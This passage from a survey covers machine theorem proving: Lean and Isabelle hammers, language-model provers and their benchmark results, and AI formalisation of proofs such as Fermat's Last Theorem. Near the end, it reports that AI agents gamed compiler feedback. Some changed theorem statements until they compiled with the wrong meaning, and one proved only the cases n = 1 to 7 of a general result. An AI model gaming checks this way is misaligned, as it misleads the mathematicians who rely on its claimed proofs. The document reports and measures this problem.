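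Several Lean tactics need no outside prover or translation. Users can call `omega`, the arithmetic tactic from the even-number proof, without naming any premises. `grind` handles a wider range of goals. It collects equations and their consequences, so from a = b it also derives f(a) = f(b). It looks for library theorems whose patterns match expressions in the goal, splits the problem into cases and calls specialized procedures for arithmetic and algebra.

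Grind uses hand-tuned rules to choose theorems and case splits. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) tried to improve those choices with machine learning. Four models built to predict the right case split did no better than chance. A change that helped one proof could break another, so the researchers ran their learned methods only after ordinary grind had failed. One of these methods, a one-step lookahead, proved five theorems on which grind had timed out.

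### How many goals hammers close

In the first large test of Sledgehammer, the 2010 "Judgement Day" study, Sascha Böhme and Tobias Nipkow ran it with three provers on 1,240 goals from existing Isabelle proofs. It proved 48 per cent of them, which surprised most Isabelle users and which *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) calls "astounding". Some of those goals were also easy for Isabelle's ordinary tactics. *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer, a Practical Link* uses a stricter measure and reports that Sledgehammer proved 38 per cent of the goals that the standard automatic tactics could not.

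In the table, "selected" means that the software chose premises from the library, and "supplied" means that the testers took the premises from the existing human proof.

| Test | Goals | Premises | Time | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement Day, 3 provers | 1,240 Isabelle goals | selected | 2 minutes per prover | 48% |
| Desharnais and colleagues, 17 provers in many settings | 5,000 Isabelle goals | selected | 30 seconds per run | 70.1%, without rebuilding |
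| Bartl and colleagues, 3 provers | 5,000 Isabelle goals | selected | about 34 seconds per successful call | 64.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues, LeanHammer | 500 Mathlib theorems | selected | up to 300 seconds | 33.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues, LeanHammer | the same 500 | supplied | up to 300 seconds | 43.0% |
| Bodingbauer and Kovács, Vampire | 196,083 Mathlib theorems | supplied | 10 seconds | 49.1% |
| Bodingbauer and Kovács, six tools together | the same 196,083 | supplied | 10 seconds per tool | 63.7% |

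The Isabelle figures are higher partly because Isabelle goals are often single steps inside a proof, while the Mathlib tests use whole theorems, which are generally harder. Tests that supply premises from a finished proof are easier than actual use, because a hammer's user has no such proof. The Lean tools could also draw on earlier theorems in the library, which sometimes include an equivalent result.

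In Bodingbauer and Kovács's tests, Vampire proved 21,158 theorems that none of the other five tools proved. Those five, which include grind and aesop, together proved 52.9 per cent of the theorems tested, so outside search still added a good deal to Lean's own automation in October 2026.

The survey *QED at Large* (2020) reports that CoqHammer re-proved 44.5 per cent of Rocq's standard library, but warns that such rates are a poor guide to performance on a project in progress, where users keep reformulating their goals. Rates also vary with the subject. He and colleagues report success rates of 94.0 per cent for crush and 85.0 per cent for grind on 754 claims, mostly from program verification.

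### Where hammers fail

Zhu and colleagues also recorded the stage at which LeanHammer failed when run without aesop and given the premises from the human proofs. Translation failed for 21.7 per cent of the theorems, Zipperposition found no proof for another 43.6 per cent, and rebuilding the proof failed for 1.6 per cent. LeanHammer proved the remaining 33.1 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent when it used selected premises.

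Search fails more often than any other stage of a hammer, even when it has every premise from the human proof. Missing premises are still a serious problem, and *Magnushammer* (2023) identifies premise selection as Sledgehammer's main bottleneck.

Some of those failures involve induction, which proves a property for all natural numbers by showing that 0 has it and that if a number has it, so does the next. The rule applies to every property, so first-order logic cannot express it as a single premise. A translator would have to supply separate copies for particular properties, and the property needed may not appear in the goal. Suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is a perfect square. Knowing that one such sum is a square is not enough to prove that the next one is. The induction works for the stronger claim that the sum equals n², but somebody has to think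 of that claim. Sledgehammer leaves out induction rules by default.

Reasoning about functions is less of an obstacle now that several provers accept higher-order problems directly. But in the test by Desharnais and colleagues, cvc5 and Vampire did better when given the functions in first-order form. Only 146 of the 3,321 goals that the provers closed in the main comparison required a higher-order format.

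Rebuilding a proof found by an outside prover rarely fails. Bartl and colleagues counted 164 failures among 3,373 such proofs (4.9 per cent) when metis was the only one-line tactic allowed. In normal use, Sledgehammer also tries other tactics.

Proof length matters more. Almost all the theorems LeanHammer proved have human proofs of one or two lines, usually with no more than eight premises. Blanchette likewise recommends Sledgehammer for short proofs that combine a few existing lemmas.

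Users have adapted by writing proofs as a series of small claims. *Thor* (2022) gives the example of an Isabelle proof that √2 is irrational. The usual argument supposes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms and shows that a and b are both even, which is impossible. A person writes the intermediate claims, some as small as b² ≠ 0, and calls Sledgehammer on each one. Sledgehammer finds all the premises, but the person decides which claims to prove and in what order. On the five-level scale, the hammer works at level 1 and the person at level 2.

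Splitting a claim into smaller ones can let a hammer succeed where it would otherwise fail. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) gives the example of a lemma about removing a node from a graph. CoqHammer cannot prove the whole lemma, but it can prove many of the smaller goals after somebody splits it up. Language-model provers can also do the splitting and call a hammer as a tool. In the system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), Sledgehammer performs poorly on the original goals, but it can often finish a proof after the search has simplified the goal.

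## How language-model provers plan lemmas and fill gaps

A hammer looks for a proof of whatever goal a person gives it, while a language-model prover can also choose smaller claims to prove on the way. These provers have used three designs, often in combination: searching one tactic at a time, writing a whole proof and repairing it using Lean's error messages, and writing a plan with stated gaps and then filling each gap.

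### Searching one tactic at a time

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, treats a proof as a single-player game. A position is a goal with its hypotheses, and a move is a tactic. Its neural network takes a position and produces a list of suggested tactics and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Lean runs each suggestion and either rejects it or returns the goals that remain.

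A small example comes from *Aristotle* (2025), the report by the company Harmonic on its prover of that name. If p holds, and q or r also holds, then either p and q both hold or p and r both hold. With `h` as the name of the hypothesis p ∧ (q ∨ r), a search might build this tree:

```
goal: (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r)
├─ left                               goal: p ∧ q
│  └─ constructor                     goals: p, and q (no proof exists)
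└─ obtain ⟨hp, hq | hr⟩ := h          one goal for each case
   ├─ q holds: exact Or.inl ⟨hp, hq⟩  done
   └─ r holds: exact Or.inr ⟨hp, hr⟩  done
```

The tactic `left` commits the proof to the first alternative, p ∧ q, which is a mistake because q may be false when r is true. The tactic `obtain` splits the hypothesis into two cases, and one more tactic finishes each.

At every position s, AlphaProof follows the tactic a with the highest score:

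```
score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s) · √(total tries at s) / (tries of a + 1)
Q(s, a)     = γ^(d − 1)
```

Here d is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish, and γ is a constant below 1, so Q is larger when fewer tactics seem to remain. The weight π(a|s) reflects how strongly the network suggests the tactic. The second term shrinks as the search tries a tactic more often, so the search eventually tries tactics it has neglected. The factor c(s) sets the strength of this effect and grows slowly with the number of visits.

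Suppose that γ is 0.9 and c is 1, that the network gives `left` a weight of 0.7 and `obtain` 0.3, and that it first estimates two tactics to finish by way of `left` and three by way of `obtain`. These are the scores, with made-up numbers:

```
                       left                        obtain
after one try each     0.90 + 0.7·√2/2 = 1.39      0.81 + 0.3·√2/2 = 1.02
after one more try     0.59 + 0.7·√3/3 = 0.99      0.81 + 0.3·√3/2 = 1.07
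```

The search follows `left` again and arrives at the goal q, which looks far from a proof. The average estimate for `left` rises from two tactics to six, so its score drops below that of `obtain`, and the search turns to `obtain`. In each round, the program follows the best scores down to an unexplored position, gets new tactics and an estimate from the network, and passes the estimate back up the path.

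One successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but a tactic succeeds only if the search proves every goal it leaves, such as both cases that `obtain` creates. AlphaProof therefore uses a different rule at such a split, replacing Q with 1 − Q so that it works on the case that looks hardest. If that case has no proof, the search loses no time on the easier one.

Tactics can also introduce new objects. In Hubert and colleagues' illustration, one tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, the key object in a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes. A search over tactics can therefore go beyond level 1 of the five-level scale.

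Aristotle searches in a similar way but uses a much larger model, with over 200 billion parameters. Each move can contain several tactics and prose comments. Aristotle merges identical positions reached by different routes. It also tries to prove the negation of each goal so that it can abandon false ones.

### Learning from checked proofs

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, strengthening whatever behavior earns a reward. It is hard to tell which prose proofs deserve a reward, but Lean's kernel checks formal proofs automatically and with very little computation.

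AlphaProof's network first learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. It then needed far more problems for practice by trial and error than people had written in Lean, so the DeepMind team had a language model translate about one million prose problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of these translations misstate the original problem, but this matters little for training because the network can still try to prove or disprove them. For each attempt, the program chose at random whether to seek a proof or a disproof. The network learned from each success to suggest the tactics that had worked and to estimate the number of steps left. The program discarded failed attempts.

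This training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's specialised AI chip), and the translation took about 100,000 more.

The same principle works for models that write whole proofs. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes sampling a group of complete proofs for each statement, compiling them all, and rewarding each one according to whether it compiles. The model trained on problems it could prove in 2 to 16 of 32 tries. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model can't learn anything from comparing them.

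AlphaProof keeps learning while it attempts a hard problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simplified cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. The network trains on these variants as it did on the original 80 million statements, until it proves the target or the computing budget runs out. Hubert and colleagues measured the gain on PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate Putnam competition problems written in Lean. Of the problems kept out of training, AlphaProof proved 27.9 per cent with two minutes on one TPU, 39.4 per cent with 12 hours and 56.1 per cent with 500 TPU-days of learning per problem.

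At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. One of the three was that year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days, while contestants get a few hours. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

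Aristotle also learns during an attempt. It tries the main problem and many lemmas, retrains on records of those searches, and tries again. Harmonic found this particularly useful for problems with unfamiliar definitions, about which the library has few facts.

### Writing whole proofs and repairing them

A model that checks with Lean after every tactic has little opportunity to develop an overall argument. Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, instead reasons at length in prose, writes a complete Lean file and revises it using the compiler's response. For example, if a model writes `exists a + b + 1` in the even-number proof, Lean returns the false equation that `omega` could not prove, and the model rewrites the proof with the right witness.

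In its lightest setting, *Seed-Prover* (2025) makes 8 to 16 attempts at a proof and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times. The paper reports that this was enough to prove the second problem of IMO 2022, which takes up to 8,192 attempts without revision. Some revisions fix only the Lean syntax, while others replace the argument.

Rewriting the entire file after each error is wasteful, and later systems work in smaller pieces. The model in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) submits one lemma at a time, keeps each lemma that compiles, and can search Mathlib or run a short Python program between submissions. During reinforcement learning, the average number of tool calls per proof fell from about 15 to 10, and the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50 to nearly 90 per cent.

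Moalla, Rammal and colleagues at Meta (2026) carried this furthest in *h1*, which describes a program that gives a general-purpose language model a Lean file to edit. Lean compiles the file after each edit and returns the errors and open goals. When the model submits the file, a separate checker compares it with the original statement. If the checker rejects it, a model summarizes what worked and what failed, and the work continues from there until the budget runs out. One accepted proof took 1,123 of these rounds, and another was 7,124 lines long.

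Details of the loop strongly affect how many problems a prover solves. With the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 proved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while a system that regenerates its complete proof after each round of feedback proved 18. More than 40 per cent of the second system's failed compilations came from trying to import library files that do not exist. The interval between summaries also matters, and an intermediate one worked best. h1 proved 50 of the 100 problems with a summary after every turn, 72 with one every ten turns, and 60 with one every 200 turns. A long record of past attempts costs little to reread, but the model apparently makes poorer use of it.

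Models also stop too soon. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, proved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems in these tests, and 73 when given h1's tools and instructions. The same model proved 83 inside h1, which automatically starts another round when a proof is rejected. In a newer benchmark, *AutoformBench* (2026), an agent that reports failure before using a tenth of its budget gets a message saying it has not worked hard enough.

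### Sketching a proof and filling the gaps

In the third design, the model writes lemmas without proofs and derives the theorem from them. Lean has a keyword for a missing proof, `sorry`, which makes the compiler accept a statement provisionally. The fact that the first n odd numbers add up to a perfect square, which induction cannot prove directly, could have this sketch:

```
lemma odd_sum (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
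  sorry

theorem odd_sum_is_square (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ k, ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = k ^ 2 := by
  exact ⟨n, odd_sum n⟩
```

The lemma gives the sum of the first n odd numbers exactly, as n². Lean verifies that the theorem follows from the lemma, so the only remaining gap is the lemma's proof. Induction fills it, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)².

Lean would accept a proof sketch whose only lemma restated the theorem, though that sketch would make no progress. Compiling a sketch can show that its lemmas are enough to prove the theorem, but not that they are true or any easier to prove.

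ByteDance tried to train a model to avoid useless sketches. *Seed-Prover 1.5* defines a good sketch as one in which every lemma is true and the hardest lemma is easier than the original statement. During training, a sketch earned a reward only if it compiled, contained at least three lemmas and scored at least 0.7 out of 1 from a language model acting as grader. A sketch with any false lemma was rejected. The grader only estimates difficulty, whereas the kernel verifies proofs, so this training signal is weaker than the one for finished proofs.

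The complete system works in a loop:

1. A language model writes a proof in prose.
2. The sketch model turns the prose into Lean lemmas with gaps.
3. A prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma, with nine tries in three groups of three.
4. If it disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch. If it can do neither, the system treats the lemma as a new theorem and starts again at step 1.

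The loop splits lemmas up to four levels deep. If the problem is still unsolved, it starts again, keeping every lemma proved so far. Given up to ten days on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem, the system proved 580 of 660 Putnam problems. It solved most of them in the first few hours and the last after more than two days.

Splitting a failed lemma again and again can use up a program's whole budget if the overall strategy is wrong. The system in *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) can therefore rewrite the entire plan. It writes a dependency graph of definitions and lemmas, in which each lemma lists the results its proof may use. Separate provers then work on all the lemmas at once. When a prover fails, it diagnoses the lemma as either false, with a verified counterexample if possible, or true but too hard. The system corrects or drops a false lemma, adds intermediate steps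 toward a hard one, and keeps the lemmas it has already proved.

Aristotle uses a language model to plan lemmas for its tree search. The model writes a prose proof, breaks it into a chain of lemmas with very short proofs, and states them in Lean. The search then tries to prove each lemma. If it fails, the model revises the list, which is marked to show which lemmas the search proved. The model's instructions give two possible reasons for the failure, a wrong strategy or steps that are too large.

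In Seed-Prover's heaviest setting, a model starts by proposing about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, without a plan for the proof. For example, it might propose that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, or that it repeats at regular intervals. The prover tries to prove or disprove every conjecture, which yields several thousand facts after days of work. It then tries to prove the theorem from a few hundred of the best. This approach proved two IMO 2025 problems that lighter settings had not. The model does not need to see a route to the solution in advance, but most of the computation goes into facts that the final proof never uses.

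### Prose proofs and their hidden gaps

General reasoning models can write proofs in ordinary mathematical language instead of Lean. At IMO 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores this way, with human judges grading their solutions. Aristotle and Seed-Prover each solved five of the six problems with machine-checked proofs, using separate programs for the geometry problem. No system that reached a gold-medal score solved the sixth problem.

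At the time, models that wrote proofs in prose were far more efficient than formal provers. *Seed-Prover 1.5* compares DeepSeek-Math-V2, whose prose proofs earned a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition, to AlphaProof, which solved 56 per cent of an easier mix of Putnam problems using 500 TPU-days per problem.

A gap in a prose proof can be hard to see. Harmonic gives an example from Aristotle's work on the fourth problem of IMO 2025, which concerns infinite sequences of positive whole numbers. A prose draft stated that once the sequence takes one downward step, it becomes strictly decreasing, and that this is possible only if it eventually becomes constant. But a constant sequence is not strictly decreasing, and no infinite sequence of positive whole numbers can decrease strictly forever. The draft had used "decreasing" with three different meanings. Its main idea was sound,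 and Aristotle repaired the argument while translating it into Lean, because the faulty steps would not compile.

Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, links such errors to how general-purpose models produce text. Each sentence follows well from the one before, but most models keep no mechanically checked record of what they have established so far. A proof assistant keeps this record as hypotheses and open goals.

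Chung and colleagues had DeepSeek models write prose proofs in a separate step, then gave these to Goedel-Architect as a guide. With the prose proofs and four attempts, it proved 597 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, up from 508 with one attempt and no prose. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts.

### How good the chosen lemmas are

A system that receives a theorem and returns lemmas is doing level 2 work, which users of a hammer had to do themselves. Few studies directly measure the quality of such lemmas, but there is indirect evidence.

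The model's first plan is often not good enough. Goedel-Architect proved 200 Putnam problems from its first plans and 508 after sixteen rounds of revision, so about three fifths of its successes depended on changing the plan after some lemmas had failed. Harmonic likewise describes Aristotle's lemma lists as noisy, with gaps in the prose and errors in the Lean statements, though they contain enough useful lemmas to improve on search alone.

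Useful lemmas tend to be hard to prove. ByteDance's team ranked the facts in Seed-Prover's collection partly by how rarely the prover had proved them, and found that rarely proved lemmas were often crucial to the final proof. A good plan therefore isolates the difficulty in a few statements, so that the prover can devote the rest of its computation to them.

Some plans also include definitions that the problem does not suggest. For an IMO 2025 problem about functions f on the positive whole numbers that satisfy a divisibility condition, Aristotle defined the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1 and used it in several lemmas. For a problem about a two-player game, it introduced the quantity k√2/(2k − 1), which determines who wins. These are new concepts in the sense of level 5, but small ones that serve a single proof, like Cook's variables for the pigeonhole principle.

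Researchers disagree about whether a system needs a separate planning stage. Moalla and colleagues ran h1, which has none, on all of PutnamBench with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model in Goedel-Architect. With one long attempt per problem, h1 proved 598 problems at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect proved 597 at $1.47 each, using four attempts and prose proofs. The comparison is strong because both systems used the same model.

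The builders of Numina-Lean-Agent designed a special workflow for the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition. One agent split the proof and others filled in the parts, with a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000. Moalla and colleagues gave the same problem to GPT-5.2 alone inside h1, which proved it for $81.52. Numina's main model was Claude Opus 4.5 rather than GPT-5.2, so the saving does not all come from the simpler design.

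Elaborate systems still have a few advantages. AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 DeepMind system that evolves many proof plans in parallel, solved a Paul Erdős problem that h1 failed to solve in sixteen attempts. On five other Erdős problems, with the same underlying model, one long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time at $121 per success, while the full AlphaProof Nexus succeeded 76 per cent of the time at $317 per success.

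In h1 the model still has to decide which lemmas to state, but it does so during its own reasoning instead of at a stage fixed by the program, so these results do not show that planning is unnecessary. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,083 runs of an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) in another simple system. In mathematics, 24 per cent of the turns in the first tenth of a run contained more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is roughly a short word), compared with under 2 per cent in the last tenth. Long reasoning followed by many quick checks is what one would expect if the model settles its approach early, although the length of the reasoning does not measure how good the approach is.

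### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

PutnamBench was still a hard test in late 2025, but a year later it no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another. The figures below use different units for computing and come from different versions of the benchmark, so they show the trend but not an exact ranking.

| System | Reported | Proved | Conditions | Compute or cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
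| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | about 50% | medium setting | 18 days on an H20 chip |
| AlphaProof | November 2025 | 56.1% of held-out problems | learning during the attempt | 500 TPU-days |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 580 of 660 | repeated splitting | 10 days on an H20 chip |
| Goedel-Architect | June 2026 | 508 of 672 | one plan, 16 revisions | $0.44 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | 672 of 672 | extra attempts on the last two | $17.86 |
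| Eureka | November 2026 | 670 of 672 | restarts from saved work | $0.17 |

In spring 2026, according to *Beyond the Library* (2026), the leading entry had proved 94.8 per cent of the problems at an average of $54 each. By 13 November, Ganguly and colleagues counted five entries at 100 per cent. One of the five cost as little as Eureka, though it used two corrected statements. Eureka's model had no special training in proof. The $0.17 for Eureka covers its tokens, including those used in failed attempts, at the developer's off-peak rates.

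Many Putnam problems are decades old and have published solutions, which a model may have seen in training, so new contests are a fairer test. In October 2026 Moalla and colleagues reported that h1 proved all six problems of IMO 2026 at about $8 per problem, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released before the contest. Eureka proved five of the six. Across three recent contests, Eureka's first recorded runs proved only 5 of the 24 problems, but restarts from the unfinished work brought the total to 22.

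At research level the record is more mixed but improving quickly. FATE-X has 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 33 of them in December 2025, and h1 proved 90 the following October. h1 also proved 14 of 23 qualifying-exam theorems and 78 of 100 research conjectures that people had already settled. Moalla and colleagues also tried 236 statements listed as open and settled eight. Some other successes were disproofs of statements with a mistake in the Lean version. In January 2026 Aristotle became the first AI system to solve an Erdős problem on its own, as Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, and far more famous problems followed that autumn.

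On at least one benchmark, missing definitions are now a larger obstacle than difficult steps. StochBench contains 450 statements about random processes from graduate courses. Eureka proved 111 of the 114 that use definitions from Mathlib or from the benchmark itself. The other 336 concern objects that Mathlib does not define, so the statements list the properties of those objects as hypotheses. Eureka proved 243 of these. *AutoformBench* requires an agent to build whatever missing definitions and lemmas it needs before it can start on the proof.

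## Turning written proofs into machine-checked ones

Formalising a finished proof is the clearest case of tedious work that people have handed to machines, because the author has already found the ideas. In *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, a Scientific American interview given after his 2023 Freiman–Ruzsa project, Tao estimated that formalising a proof takes about ten times as much effort as writing it the usual way. Autoformalisation, in which AI does this work, has since cut the time for some large projects from years to days.

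### From a prose sentence to Lean

Formalisers usually start from a blueprint, a plan that lists the definitions and lemmas of a proof and records which depend on which. They then state each lemma in Lean, prove the lemmas separately and combine them.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe an online platform for this work and illustrate it with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. The corners of an n-dimensional cube correspond to the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, and two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in one place. Huang showed that any set containing more than half the corners has a member with at least √n neighbours in the set. His proof uses eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of a matrix A is a number λ for which Ax = λx has a nonzero solution x. The plan has four lemmas:

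```
A. The cube has a symmetric matrix, with one row and column per corner,
   whose entries are 1 or −1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise.
B. Its eigenvalues are √n and −√n, each occurring 2^(n−1) times.
C. Deleting k rows and the matching columns of a symmetric matrix leaves a
   largest eigenvalue no smaller than the (k+1)th largest of the original.
D. In a graph with a matrix like the one in A, some vertex has at least
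   as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue.
```

The proof of the theorem deletes the matrix rows and columns for the corners outside the set. There are fewer than 2^(n−1) of these corners, so by B and C the remaining matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √n. By A and D, some corner in the set then has at least √n neighbours in the set.

Lemma D is one sentence in prose. In Lean, adapted from the version on the platform and with `sorry` in place of the proof, it looks like this:

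```
theorem degree_bound {V : Type*} [Fintype V] [DecidableEq V] [Nonempty V]
    {A : Matrix V V ℝ} (hsymm : A.IsHermitian)
    (hentries : ∀ i j, A i j ∈ ({-1, 0, 1} : Set ℝ))
    (adj : V → V → Prop) [DecidableRel adj]
    (hzero : ∀ i j, ¬ adj i j → A i j = 0) :
    ∃ v, hsymm.eigenvalues₀ ⟨0, Fintype.card_pos⟩
      ≤ Fintype.card {u // adj u v} := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces a finite set V of vertices and requires it to have at least one, a condition left unstated in the prose. The next lines add a symmetric matrix A with entries −1, 0 or 1, a relation `adj` that holds between neighbours, and the condition that A is 0 wherever `adj` fails. The conclusion is that, for some vertex v, the first eigenvalue of A in Mathlib's descending list is at most the number of vertices adjacent to v.

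On paper, the proof takes two sentences. Let x be an eigenvector of A for its largest eigenvalue λ, and let v be the vertex where x is largest in absolute value. Then λx_v is a sum of at most one term for each neighbour of v, and no term is larger than x_v in absolute value, so v has at least λ neighbours. The Lean proof must first connect Mathlib's two ways of indexing eigenvalues, by position in a sorted list and by vertex, a step the written proof does not need.

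When many AI agents edit the same files, they get in one another's way, and one change can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues keep each statement on Prove2Me in a separate file from its proofs. The file for Huang's theorem can then import the statements of lemmas A to D and derive the theorem from them before anyone has proved them. An agent can prove a lemma by submitting a proof of exactly the stated type, or refute it by proving the negation.

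### The Freiman–Ruzsa project

Tao's volunteers divided their work in a similar way in 2023. He announced the project on 13 November, four days after posting the paper. Within a day Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student, had drafted a blueprint with 13 sections. The group spent much of the first week on probability theory missing from Mathlib, such as Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. On 22 November Tao posted 22 lemmas for people to claim. Hartnett recounts that six days later Tao had more volunteers than tasks, and that one volunteer finished a new task in 46 minutes.

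More than 20 people took part. Lean checked their proofs, so Tao did not need to. Tao wrote on the social network Mathstodon that a blueprint lets people prove a lemma without understanding the whole argument, and lets people who understand the argument improve the plan without knowing Lean.

This was a favourable case because the paper used relatively simple techniques and Mathlib already had most of the definitions. Johan Commelin, director of the Mathlib Initiative, pointed out that the project's high profile had also attracted help that other projects could not expect.

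### Two years of AI formalisation

The later projects needed far fewer people. Math Inc.'s *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) announced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, a precise estimate of how common primes are. Josef Urban had language models formalise a topology textbook for the proof checker Megalodon. The models wrote most of the code in two weeks on subscriptions costing about $100, according to FeedBagel's *Autoformalization Project Achieves 130,000 Lines of Topology in Two Weeks Using LLMs*.

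In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided the company's model Sol in formalising an AI-found counterexample to a claim of Erdős. The argument depends on global class field theory, a deep part of number theory. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard writes that a year earlier he had thought formalising that theory was a fantasy. The Fermat formalisation followed in August.

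| Project | Finished | Who wrote the code | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, for comparison | ongoing | over 700 people | nine years | 2.3 million |
| Strong prime number theorem | 2025 | the Gauss agent | three weeks | 25,000 |
| Topology textbook | January 2026 | language models | two weeks | 130,000 |
| Erdős counterexample | June 2026 | Sol, steered by one person | three weeks | 1.2 million |
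| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | dozens of Claude agents | 11 days | 13 million |

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November is longer still, at 17 million lines. Line counts exaggerate the growth, since AI-written code is wordy. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are automatically generated boilerplate.

The Fermat agents also did much of the planning. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and otherwise only commented on priorities or encouraged the agents. The agents followed a published account of Andrew Wiles's proof and stated some 29,500 theorems. They checked one another's statements before proving them and caught several false ones. On the fourth day, one agent questioned another's estimate that a lemma would take a few days, because the proposed proof relied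 on a theorem that the project had estimated at months of work. The agent found a shortcut that worked for the curve Wiles's argument needs, though not for the lemma as stated.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* credits the later success to Prove2Me, whose dependency graph showed the agents what to attempt next. The run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts their cost at $300,000, using the list rate for a comparable model. Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant for his own Fermat project.

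Tao runs a project to formalise explicit estimates in number theory. A typical result is that for x ≥ e³⁰, the sum of the logarithms of all primes up to x differs from x by at most 5.9651 × 10⁻⁷ · x. Papers in this area consist largely of routine calculation, and a single arithmetic slip can spoil every later bound, according to IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*. Tao's slides, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (2026), report that many published tables were wrong in the last digit because of rounding. The Lean versions therefore include a safety margin.

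On 21 June 2026 Tao wrote on Mathstodon that over the previous few weeks AI had completed almost every formalisation task in this project within hours. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, an essay on the post, adds that volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had recently needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks. Some of those weeks would have been spent waiting for a volunteer, so the comparison overstates the gain in working speed. But it does compare AI with people on the same routine work in the same project.

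### When the formal statement is wrong

The main remaining danger is a correct Lean proof of the wrong statement. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2 per cent of them, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections, so at least 23.8 per cent of the statements had compiled with the wrong meaning.

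An agent that gets feedback from Lean can remove an error message by changing the theorem. The feedback greatly increased the number of translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test for preserving the original meaning.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the same statements in a single attempt, and the judges rejected 54 of the results. A closer review, also by AI models, found real translation errors in only four of these. Some errors probably remain among the accepted translations, since in earlier audits people disagreed with about 4 per cent of acceptances.

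Whole books are harder to formalise. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, used a language model to audit three AI formalisations. The model judged that the Lean statement differed from the prose in 18 per cent of cases for a combinatorics textbook, 25 per cent for the output of a system called M2F, and 42 per cent for their own formalisation of a book on numerical analysis. Mathlib covers little numerical analysis, so the agent formalising that book had to build much of the theory itself.

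The Lean code that compiled included statements that covered only one part of a definition with several parts, and others that added hypotheses the book does not have. For a theorem in the numerical analysis book about matrices of any size n, the agent proved only the cases n = 1 to 7, each separately, and these also compiled.

Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the judge's verdicts on their own formalisation and agreed with 18. In the other two, the judge had wrongly reported a difference, so the 42 per cent is somewhat too high. The M2F figure is the least certain, because the judge mostly compared the Lean code with M2F's own prose summaries instead of the books. *M2F* (2026) reports that people checked every theorem statement used as a proof target in its evaluation and found nothing to correct. The two audits used different standards and may have covered different statements.

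Rates also depend on the task. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses Lean to check answers to mathematics problems, and estimates that only about 43 per cent of the proved statements captured the problem. Nearly a quarter were trivial identities of the form X = X. The estimate is based on 45 examples and one annotator.

Another test takes less work and applies to problems with a single correct answer. If Lean can prove the formal version for two different answers, the formal version is wrong. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), this test flagged 1.8 per cent of problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5.4 per cent of statements in an evaluation of other translation models. The test misses wrong statements that allow only one answer.

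### What people still have to check

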